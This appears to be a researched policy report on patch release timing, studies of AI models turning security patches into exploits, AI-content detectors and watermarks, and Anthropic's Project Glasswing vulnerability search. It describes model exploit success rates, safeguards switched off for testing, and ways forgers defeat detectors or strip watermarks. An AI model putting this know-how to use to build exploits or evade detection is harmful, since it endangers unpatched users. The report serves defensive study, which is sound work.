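Automatic updating removes several causes of delay, because the owner does not have to hear about the flaw, judge its importance or find time to install the fix. Chrome's results in the study by Nappa and colleagues are consistent with this, as are the short patching times Qualys found for office computers and the large gaps between vendors that Kenna and Cyentia measured.

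These comparisons are all observational. Vendors tend to automate updates for programs that are easy to restart, and those would be quicker to patch by hand too. A failure after an update is an annoyance in a browser but could stop production in a factory's control system. Some of the difference in speed between automatic and manual patching therefore comes from the machines being patched, and turning on automatic updates everywhere would not make every owner patch as fast as Chrome users do.

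Automatic updates do not reach copies of a program that other software installed elsewhere on the machine, or copies whose owners have turned updates off. They also cannot begin until the vendor releases a version containing the fix. In Anthropic's study of patches, one Firefox fix was public 18 days before the version that included it, according to The Hacker News. A mistake in an automatic update spreads as quickly as a fix does, unless the vendor sends the update to a small group of users first.

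Where automatic updates work, though, most machines can be patched within days, and the earlier illustration favored release in that case. A developer that finds a flaw in a self-updating browser can release the patch with some confidence. If the flaw is in a router that somebody has to update by hand, the release needs more preparation, such as warning the owners or giving them a temporary protection first.

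### Deadlines based on risk

Few flaws are ever attacked and hurried patching can cause outages, so owners gain most by rushing only some patches. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 suggest that roughly 14 out of 1,000 published flaws would be attacked. Attackers would already be using three of them at publication, and would start on two more within a month and the other nine later. An owner who took a month to install each patch would be too slow for about five flaws. If one rushed update in 200 caused an outage (an invented rate), rushing a separate update for each of the 1,000 flaws would cause about five outages and speed up protection against those five flaws.

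The US government changed its rules in this direction on June 10, 2026. CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off lower-risk ones. According to ExecutiveGov, the deadline depends on four things:

- whether the machine is exposed to the public internet;
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities;
- whether an attacker can fully automate the attack;
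- how much control a successful attack would give.

Agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four conditions, and two weeks or two months for less serious ones, according to Paubox. The directive replaces two older ones that gave agencies weeks for even the most urgent flaws. When CISA tried the new rules on the flaws at one large agency, only 1% fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reported. The change also affects private companies, because FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by December 7, 2026.

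Three days is much faster than organizations have managed so far. In the Qualys data, 68% of cases were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw, and in the 2023 data, organizations fixed more than 60% of catalog flaws after CISA's deadline. The new rules require that speed for far fewer flaws, which makes them more realistic, but there are no figures yet on whether agencies are complying.

The three-day deadline also depends on CISA knowing about an attack. Garrity reports that in the first half of 2026, attackers tried 61 newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. For the other 49, an agency could follow the directive exactly and still be open to attack for weeks. The rule also doesn't protect the first victims of any flaw, because the flaw enters the catalog only after they are attacked. A deadline that starts when attacks are detected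 works best if attackers are slow to exploit a flaw after its patch appears, so a tool that lets many of them build exploits within hours would weaken it.

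## Experiments in turning patches into exploits

Researchers have tested how quickly attackers could turn a patch into an exploit by giving patches to a program or an AI model and measuring how far it gets. By 2026, AI models could often use a patch to trigger the flaw it fixes and crash the unpatched software. Building a working exploit was much harder, but the strongest model tested did it for about four in ten patches, often within hours.

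### The first automatic exploits

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues described software that compared a program before and after a patch, then searched for an input that would exploit the unpatched version. They tried it on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each, usually within a few minutes. For three of the five flaws, they knew of no public exploit. The software worked only on flaws that the vendor had fixed by adding a check on incoming data, but many common flaws are fixed that way.

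The team worried most about vendors that send out a patch gradually. At the time, 80% of the computers using Windows Update took about 24 hours just to check for a new patch. If an attacker who got the patch early could build an exploit in minutes, many owners would face attacks before they could update. Brumley and colleagues concluded that people with the patch "should be considered armed with an exploit".

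Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that these were not working exploits. Brumley and colleagues had counted as an exploit any input that made a program break a chosen safety rule, and one of theirs only froze the computer. The objection is slightly overstated, because another exploit read protected files, and at least two could take control of a program after repeated attempts.

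But Errata Security was right about how much work remained. An attacker has to find what changed, work out what input would trigger the flaw, get that input to the right part of the program, gain control, and adapt the exploit to different systems. The new software mainly automated the search for the input, which rarely took an expert more than a couple of minutes, while gaining control could take days. Errata Security did not find this reassuring, because experts were already doing all of it by hand, and somebody would probably have a working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch.

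### Sending out patches more safely

Brumley and colleagues suggested three ways to reduce the advantage of getting a patch early, and saw problems with each:

- Vendors could disguise a patch by changing much more of the program than the fix requires. Better comparison tools might see through the disguise, though, and the extra changes might slow the program down.
- Vendors could send out the patch in encrypted form and publish a short key later. Everyone who had the patch could then install it at the same moment, but they would all wait longer for the fix, and computers that were offline would still fall behind.
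- Computers could pass the patch to one another, so that everyone received it at about the same time. It was unclear whether this would be fast enough.

Encryption and faster delivery shorten only the time a patch takes to arrive. Saving a day would have made little difference to the 45-day half-life that Nappa and colleagues measured. It would matter more for programs that update themselves. But vendors of those programs often release updates to a small group of users first to catch faults, and they would lose that warning if everyone unlocked the patch at once.

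### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

By 2026, AI models could do much more of the work that Errata Security had described. Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on recent patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They switched off the safeguards that restrict such work on the company's public models.

The 18 Firefox patches fixed flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code that makes web pages interactive. The models had the changed code but not Mozilla's announcement, the maintainers' test for the flaw, or internet access. Each model had three attempts per patch. A crash counted only if it occurred in the unpatched version and not the patched one, which made it likely that the model had found the flaw the patch fixed.

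Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8, the best public model in the test, triggered 11, and the older Opus 4.5 triggered two. Mythos Preview then built working exploits for eight flaws, finishing the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none.

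Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When the team gave three of the models 50 attempts at each patch, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one.

Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The 21 flaws were from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered them. Mythos Preview triggered 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 triggered 13 each. Only Mythos Preview built full exploits, which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It built eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

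These times are short compared with how long patches take to reach people. For the Firefox flaws, the median time between a fix becoming public and shipping in a release was 19 days. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues used Autopatch as the comparison. This Microsoft service, which manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Attackers used to be slower. In 2020, Mandiant published an analysis of 25 N-days, 16 of which took a month or more to exploit.

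Xiao and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview built exploits for fewer than half of the patches in either test, and the Firefox exploits took 12 hours. Specialists at Anthropic had prepared the test machines and the files that the models worked from. The reported times come from the fastest successful attempt on each flaw, so someone who tried only once would often take longer or fail.

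The tests also left out much of a real attack. The team ran Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself, so the exploits did not have to get past the rest of the browser's defenses. All the Windows flaws were local, so an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. Nobody had to find targets, deliver the exploit or avoid detection. The team also told the models how severe Mozilla considered each Firefox flaw. An attacker watching Mozilla's public code before a release would first have to work out which changes fixed security flaws.

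### Tests by other researchers

A developer may choose tasks that suit its own model, even unintentionally, so tests designed by outsiders are valuable. In *ExploitBench* (2026), Lee and Brumley, who also led the 2008 study, gave nine models the patches for 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and left the engine's usual defenses on. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 18 flaws, or 44%, the same share as in Anthropic's Firefox test. It made three attempts per flaw at an average cost of about $204 each, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, counting failed attempts.

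The eight public models found the faulty code for nearly every patch, and most of the models could trigger some of the flaws. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a complete exploit, and it did so for just one flaw and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding software. Lee and Brumley doubt that more time would have helped the other models much, because most of them failed for other reasons.

Mythos Preview also surprised the experts by carrying out an approach to one flaw that Lee and the original exploit's author had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably. However, Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on other versions of the software, and they warn against treating their scores as the success rate of real attacks. The researchers depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, but they designed the test themselves, and a program did the scoring.

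*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI models that were already public could trigger flaws in the Linux kernel when given only the patches. The task did not include building exploits, though people had already shown that all 100 flaws were exploitable. The better model triggered 56, and attempts averaged 19 minutes and $4. It did almost as well on flaws patched after its training data ended (52%) as on older ones (59%), so memorization does not explain much of its success. It triggered only 29% of the flaws that depend on precise timing, compared with 64% of the rest.

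| Test | Model | Flaws triggered | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Firefox patches (Xiao and colleagues) | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| 21 Windows kernel patches (Xiao and colleagues) | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| 41 Chrome engine patches (Lee and Brumley) | Mythos Preview | 37 | 18 |
| | GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding software | 31 | 1 |
| 100 Linux kernel patches (Pu and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56 | Not tested |

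In each of the three studies, either triggering a flaw was far easier than exploiting it, or the researchers stopped once they had triggered it. The public models in the table are no longer the newest, so their low exploit counts are weak evidence about what attackers could do by the end of 2026.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested only the harder part. Models received an input that already triggered a flaw, usually without the patch, and had to write an exploit. With standard defenses switched off, Mythos Preview completed 157 of 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 120. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with those defenses on, Mythos Preview completed only 45 and GPT-5.5 only 21. An exploit that works in a test with defenses off may therefore fail on an ordinary computer. Academic researchers designed the test, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employees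 also took part.

In the same study, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits when OpenAI's default filters were left on. The filters stopped 88% of attempts before the model had taken any action. The researchers did not test ways of getting around the filters, which a determined attacker would try.

### What to leave out of a patch

A vendor must change the faulty code to fix a flaw, but it can decide how much else to publish with the change. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, tested what happens when attackers also get an example that triggers the flaw. They set 45 tasks based on 40 flaws in Linux and Windows. Each task required one building block of an exploit, such as control over a particular location in memory, rather than a complete attack.

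With only a description of the flaw and the patch, the best model tested, Opus 4.6, completed 14 of 25 Linux tasks and one of 20 Windows tasks. When it also had an example, it completed 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks, raising its total from 15 to 31.

Jang and colleagues gave the same model the same flaws with and without an example, so their experiment is better evidence for withholding such examples than Kenna and Cyentia's attack records are.

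Vendors sometimes publish an example of how to trigger a flaw without realizing it. Lee and Brumley note that many patches come with a test that triggers the flaw, which developers use to make sure that it does not return. In their experiments, Lee and Brumley left those tests in, while Anthropic took them out. An open-source project could publish the fix first and hold back the test until most users have updated.

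The note that explains a change also helps attackers. When Pu and colleagues removed these notes, the number of flaws the better model triggered fell from 56 to 39. That is a useful reduction, but the model still triggered more than a third of the flaws when told only that the patch fixed one.

Large updates can confuse AI models too. Dahan (2025), in *Patch Wednesday*, describes a system that the internet company Akamai built to explain what Windows patches fix. In one update that changed 3,791 functions (small units of code), the system picked the wrong part of the program. That supports the React team's apparent decision to bury its fix among unrelated changes. However, the system used models from early 2025, and newer ones may handle such updates better. Errata Security warned in 2008 that disguising patches would start an arms race, delay the patches and add bugs to them, and thought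 it worth considering only for the most critical flaws.

### How defenders use the same comparison

Defenders study patches for many of the same reasons as attackers. Errata Security gives an early example involving Blaster, a worm that spread through Windows computers. The people who discovered the flaw behind Blaster refused to publish any details. The makers of one intrusion-prevention system, which blocks network traffic that matches known attacks, needed those details to write a rule to block attacks on the flaw. They compared the patched version with the old one, built their own example of an attack, and wrote the rule from that. By 2008, many security companies were doing this regularly.

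A rule like this can protect machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch, and it is often less work to write than an exploit. The defender needs to know what triggers the flaw, but does not need to take control of the machine or adapt the attack to different versions. Public AI models are also better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. In the Windows test, Opus 4.8 could have helped a defender understand 15 flaws without giving an attacker a complete exploit. The gap is smaller for stronger models such as Mythos Preview, which exploited nearly half of the flaws it triggered.

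The rule helps only people who receive it and have a suitable security product. A product that inspects network traffic, for example, may not detect someone exploiting a local flaw.

AI makes this work cheap. Akamai's system produced reports on Windows flaws for about $0.14 each, while a researcher might need weeks to do the same work by hand. In the reports that Dahan checked, the system identified the cause correctly 71% of the time. But in one case it led the researchers to investigate something unrelated to the flaw, and Dahan found that it needed close expert supervision. A wrong report may waste a day of an attacker's time, but a defender who relies on one may wrongly believe that unpatched machines are protected.

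Defenders can also use these models to decide which patches are urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and it built a full exploit for one that Microsoft considered unlikely. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers find difficult. An owner who patches in order of those ratings may leave until last some flaws that a model can exploit.

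Brumley and colleagues had already suggested that vendors could use automatic exploits to rank fixes, and Lee and Brumley propose ranking flaws by how far a model gets toward exploiting each one. The vendor has an advantage because it can run the test before anyone else sees the patch. In Anthropic's Windows test, trying to build a full exploit cost about $750 per patch, including failed attempts, which a large software company can easily afford.

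A flaw may still be exploitable after a model fails to exploit it. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 exploited 26 flaws that no other model did, even though Mythos Preview did better overall. A vendor that tested its patches with only one model would miss flaws that attackers could exploit with another.

### Faster releases and safer code

Mozilla has responded to faster attackers by publishing Firefox's small updates roughly every week instead of every month, which gives attackers less time to study a fix before users can install it. The earlier illustration of exposure can include this wait. Suppose that half of the machines still without a release install it every two days, and that attackers have an exploit half a day after the fix becomes public. If developers finish fixes at an even rate and put each one into the next weekly release, users wait an average of 3.5 days before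 they can install a fix.

| Days between public fix and release | Exposure, in machine-days per machine | Publishing the fix is better than a year of silence if the yearly chance of independent discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 21.4 | 11.5% |
| 3.5 | 5.9 | 3.2% |
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.3% |

If the wait is 19 days, publishing the fix is worse than saying nothing under Ablon and Bogart's estimate of independent discovery (5.7%) and only slightly better under Herr and colleagues' (12.7%). If the wait is 3.5 days, publishing is clearly better under both estimates. Most of the danger in the 19-day case comes before the release, when even careful users can't protect themselves. In practice, the wait may be longer than 3.5 days because developers have to test each fix.

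Microsoft usually publishes its fixes and updates together, so Windows users do not face this wait. It releases most patches once a month but sends out the most urgent ones sooner, and it can install some without a restart. Xiao and colleagues argue that monthly releases and rollouts lasting several weeks no longer make sense, because vendors chose them when experts needed weeks to build an exploit. But faster updates would give organizations more to test and less time to catch a faulty patch.

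Xiao and colleagues think a more durable solution is to have fewer flaws to patch. Developers can rewrite important parts of a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most errors where a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. They can also add defenses that block a whole type of exploit. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such defenses are worth having, since the standard ones stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits.

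These general defenses avoid the central problem with patches because they do not show attackers where a particular flaw is. They also protect people from flaws that nobody has found yet. But rewriting old software is slow, owners still have to install the new version, and memory-safe languages do not prevent mistakes unrelated to memory. For example, React2Shell was a flaw in code written in JavaScript, which is memory-safe.

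## Detectors released with text, image and video generators

A detector may stop working once forgers can run it, because they can keep changing a fake until the detector misses it. A software patch, by contrast, keeps protecting the machines that have it even after attackers have studied it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that detectors would solve the problem of AI misuse, and most of the evidence since 2019 supports them, although hidden watermarks have made detection much more accurate for images from cooperating companies.

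### GPT-2 and its detector

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the delays gave OpenAI time to study the risks and other people time to prepare. In May, OpenAI published samples of text from all four versions, including the two it was still holding back, so that researchers could start building detectors.

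The detector released with the largest version of GPT-2 recognized GPT-2's text about 95% of the time. OpenAI considered this too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. It recommended combining the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata (information about a message other than its content, such as how many accounts share an internet address). OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would help some people evade it.

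The 95% figure was also measured under favorable conditions. Half of the test texts were machine-made, and the detector had learned from output of the same model. Accuracy passed 90% only for texts longer than about 70 words. A detector trained on text generated in one way sometimes did no better than guessing on text generated in another, although choosing better training material largely fixed this. A simpler detection method's accuracy fell to 76% after the team trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews.

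OpenAI watched public forums for misuse and found people discussing it, but no sign that they had made much progress. There may therefore have been little misuse for the detector to catch, so the case is weak evidence about whether the detector protected anyone. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that they could not observe skilled groups such as government agencies.

OpenAI's other reason for releasing the largest model was that it added little to what was already public. In a survey, readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. But the version before that had scored 6.07, and as with marginal risk, small increases can add up to a large one.

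### The best generator as the best detector

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) argued that defenders need access to generators, based on tests of Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors reached 73%. The paper concluded that Grover was the best defense against the fake news it generated.

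Grover was a less accurate detector when the forger had an advantage. If the generator was larger than the detector, accuracy fell below 81%. When the detector had seen only a few articles from the forger's model, accuracy stayed around 50%, which is no better than guessing. A defender facing a new model may also have few known examples to learn from. Adding examples from a smaller version of Grover raised accuracy to about 78%.

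OpenAI's results partly contradicted the claim that a generator makes the best detector. Its GPT-2 detector used RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, and consistently did better than a detector of the same size based on GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators helps defense, but pointed out that it also makes misuse possible. OpenAI had already shown in May, by publishing samples, that a developer can help people build detectors without giving them the generator.

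### Why accuracy is not protection

In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier meant to recognize text from many companies' models. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that the classifier caught only 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI still described it as significantly more reliable than its earlier detector on text from recent models, which suggests that detectors can go out of date quickly. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

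Even a much better detector can be wrong about half of the texts it flags. Suppose a school or website checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 are machine-made, with a detector that catches 95% of machine-made texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 95 machine-made texts and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 49% of the 194 flagged texts are machine-made.

| Detector | Machine-made texts flagged, out of 100 | Human texts flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flagged texts that are machine-made |
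|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier (26% and 9%) | 26 | 891 | 3% |

The second row shows how the GPT-2 detector would have done if it made both kinds of mistake equally often. The detector in the first row classifies 98.96% of the 10,000 texts correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly. Accuracy alone is therefore nearly useless when machine-made texts are rare. If half of the texts were machine-made, the first-row detector would flag 4,750 of them and only 50 human texts, so 99% of its flags would be correct.

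The harm from these mistakes depends on how people use the detector's results. If a school punishes everyone whose essay is flagged, the detector in the first row leads to 99 false accusations. If a website only asks a moderator to look at each flagged post, the same 99 mistakes take up some staff time. Both outcomes add to the net harm of a release that relies on the detector.

### Who runs the detector and acts on the result

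Most readers will never check an article before believing it. Zellers and colleagues therefore suggested that online platforms scan news articles automatically as people upload them, much as YouTube scans videos for pornography. They wanted humans to stay involved because the detector might flag real news.

A weak detector can also be more useful to a platform than to a reader. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, working with OpenAI, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing. The Grover detector then recognized only a small percentage of the output, but it almost never flagged human writing. Suppose a similar detector flags about 20 of every 1,000 posts from a propaganda network and one of every 1,000 posts by ordinary people. A platform that saw 20 flags among the network's posts would have good reason to investigate, while someone reading a single post would probably see no warning.

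Platforms also have metadata, which Solaiman and colleagues expected to remain central to fighting abuse even as machine-written text improved. Metadata can help show that one person is running hundreds of accounts, in which case it matters little whether a machine wrote the posts. A detector of machine-written text cannot tell lies from harmless text, such as a weather report, when a machine wrote both.

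In one experiment that Solaiman and colleagues describe, a tool that highlighted unexpected words raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%. Readers with the tool would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time, and they would have to suspect a text before checking it.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

Some detectors check for a *watermark*, a known signal that the developer adds on purpose, rather than the accidental patterns used by the detectors above. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides watermarks in images, video, audio and text. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as designed to survive cropping, compression and screenshots. In text, a watermark slightly changes how often the model picks certain words, and the detector tests a passage for that pattern.

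A *provenance label* is a record of where a file came from and how people have changed it. Many companies use C2PA, an industry coalition's standard for attaching a digitally signed label to a file. The label can hold much more information than a watermark, but a screenshot of the image doesn't include it. OpenAI therefore adds both a label and a watermark to its images.

Watermark detection can be very accurate for images. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) says DeepMind researchers reported that one version of SynthID detected 99.72% of marked images even after the most damaging changes they tested, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a set of 10,000 images of which 100 were marked, that detector would flag nearly all 100 and about 10 of the others, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. The detection and false positive rates are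 Google's own figures for a version made for partners, and Google's public detector may be less accurate.

Text is much harder to mark, because there are fewer places to hide a signal and people often rewrite it. In October 2026, OpenAI began introducing a text watermark in the European Union. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and in about 95% of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words. Changing 25% of the words cut detection to 17%, and at that rate a flag in the earlier example would be right only about 15% of the time.

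A watermark detector also recognizes only output from participating generators. Google's public site covers generators from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google warns there that a file without the mark may still be AI-generated. Forgers can choose a generator that adds no mark, so a clean result means little when somebody is trying to deceive. A positive result is stronger evidence, but it does not show whether AI made a picture or only edited it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. A real photograph lightly edited with Google's tools could carry the mark, and people who disliked what it showed might use that to dismiss it.

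### How often the marks reach anyone

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) found that only 38% of 50 widely used image generators watermarked their images adequately and 8% adequately labeled deepfakes. The study counted generators rather than images, and the largest companies produce a great many of them. By October 2026, Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos.

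Few people check for the marks. Google's total was just over 100 billion in May, and its growth since then works out to roughly 570 million items a day. Google's search engine, browser and chatbot together handled about one million checks a day, or one for every 570 new items. Most of those items are presumably harmless, but the low rate of checking shows why automatic labels matter more than a site people have to visit.

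Platforms often fail to show such labels. In 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit, which used 516 posts. One cause was that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records to images from its own AI site.

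Forgers can use generators that don't mark their output. Suppose half of the fake images on a platform come from generators that do. If the platform labels two thirds of those fakes, it labels only a third of all the fakes, and the labels help only viewers who notice and believe them.

Developers' own detectors have also performed poorly. Laws in California and the EU that took effect on August 2, 2026 call for public detectors. Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS then found that seven of 13 companies had no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every test image from its own generator. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

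Watermarks have had some success in identifying fakes that circulate online. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that a hoax picture of US senator Mitch McConnell still carried its SynthID watermark after people had taken screenshots of it and shared them on several platforms. The watermark let people expose the hoax but had not stopped the picture from spreading.

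In a less successful case, The Intercept (2026) used Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check a White House photo of an arrested activist for the watermark. Gemini responded that Google's AI had altered the photo, and The Intercept published a story about it. Later checks of the photo gave different results. The problem may have been the chatbot rather than the watermark, but a journalist using Gemini could not easily have told which. Fact-checkers also had to know which tool to use. In July 2026, Gemini recognized only Google's own content, so checking an image from ChatGPT required OpenAI's site, according to the fact-checking organization Lead Stories (2026).

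### Public or restricted detectors

OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio, but only researchers and expert organizations that it approves can use its text detector. Rijo reports that OpenAI gave "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as the reason. Google moved from restricted to public access in stages. In 2025 it opened its detector to early testers, with a waitlist for journalists and researchers, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. In May 2026 it let companies such as Shutterstock and Snap try a version they could build into their own software, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026). Everyone else got access in October.

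The case for a public detector is that the target of a fake may be the only person who sees it in time. No platform moderator will see a picture that a fraudster sends privately to one employee. Public access also lets outsiders test whether a detector works, as Indicator did.

The case for restricting a detector is that forgers can use it to test their fakes before publishing them. Suppose a detector misses one fake in 20. If forgers cannot run it, it catches 19 of every 20 fakes they publish. A forger who can run it needs about 20 attempts on average to find a fake that passes, and by publishing only fakes that pass, can avoid detection entirely. Solaiman and colleagues made a similar point, observing that detection research often assumed an adversary with limited abilities.

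Google's terms require users to sign in, limit how many files they can check each day, and forbid using software to check files in bulk, according to Rijo. These limits slow down repeated testing without much inconvenience to someone with one suspicious picture. They will not stop everyone, and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that people have already made tools that they say remove SynthID marks.

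For image watermarks, public access seems the better choice. False alarms are rare, and forgers who can use a generator without a watermark gain little from testing against the detector. Public access is harder to justify for text detectors, because a teacher or employer could easily treat an unreliable result as proof. Swire's question of whether defenders can get the information privately also matters. Restricting a detector to a few large platforms would lose little protection for public posts, which the platforms can check for everybody, but it would not help people who receive fakes by email or private message.

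### Filters that users can remove

Developers sometimes publish an open-weight model with a safety filter, such as one that blocks sexual images, but anyone who runs the model can turn the filter off.

A developer can lose control of a model sooner than it planned. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). After that, anyone with a copy could avoid the online service's restrictions.

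An optional filter is useful to deployers who want it. A company building a drawing app for children has good reason to keep one, since it can protect users from images they never asked for. But the people most likely to remove a filter are those who want what it blocks. Suppose 900 of 1,000 deployers keep the filter, and the other 100 would produce 95% of the abusive images. Even a perfect filter would then prevent only 5% of those images.

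There appear to be no published figures on how many deployers keep these filters, or on how much misuse comes from those who don't. Without those figures, a developer cannot use a filter's success rate in testing to estimate how much harm it will prevent after release.

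## AI hacking capability given to defenders first

A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can choose who uses it, and users cannot switch off its safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic used this control to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. By November, Claude models had found tens of thousands of possible flaws in open-source software, but Anthropic knew of only 629 that maintainers had fixed.

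### What Anthropic held back

At the launch on April 7, Anthropic withheld the model and the details of most flaws it had found. For many of the unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Attackers cannot recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April.

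The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It argued that other models would soon have similar abilities, and that defenders should fix what they could before then.

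Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations would join the project. They included companies in power, water, health care and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

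### Found, confirmed, patched and installed

The partners mostly searched their own software, while Anthropic searched open-source projects. On May 22, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic didn't report how many flaws the partners had fixed in total. Mozilla's result is more informative because Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws in one version of its browser, which normally updates itself.

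The open-source search is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a dashboard of its progress. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and a copy of the dashboard's text that Openwall (2026) saved. The November figures come from the current dashboard, Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 of 1,752 checked | 6,009 of 6,376 checked |
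| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the first row counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The May figure for confirmed flaws covers only those that the model had rated high or critical. "Patched" means the maintainers have released a fix, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it. The number of installations matters most for net harm, but nobody has published it.

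The reviewers, mostly outside security firms, confirmed 94% of the findings they checked by November. But that rate includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. It also doesn't cover most of the reports, because Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated that figure for a wider audience. The figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which does not match the dashboard. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had noted the same mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421.

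The ledger is probably out of date. Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk, and VulnCheck traced 442 published CVE records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. VulnCheck also concluded that maintainers had fixed only 15 more flaws between early September and early November, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 in that time. Maintainers have fixed only 12% or 4% of the reported flaws, depending on which count is right.

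The severity ratings should also be discounted. According to Garrity, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic did not say who had rated the partners' 10,000 flaws.

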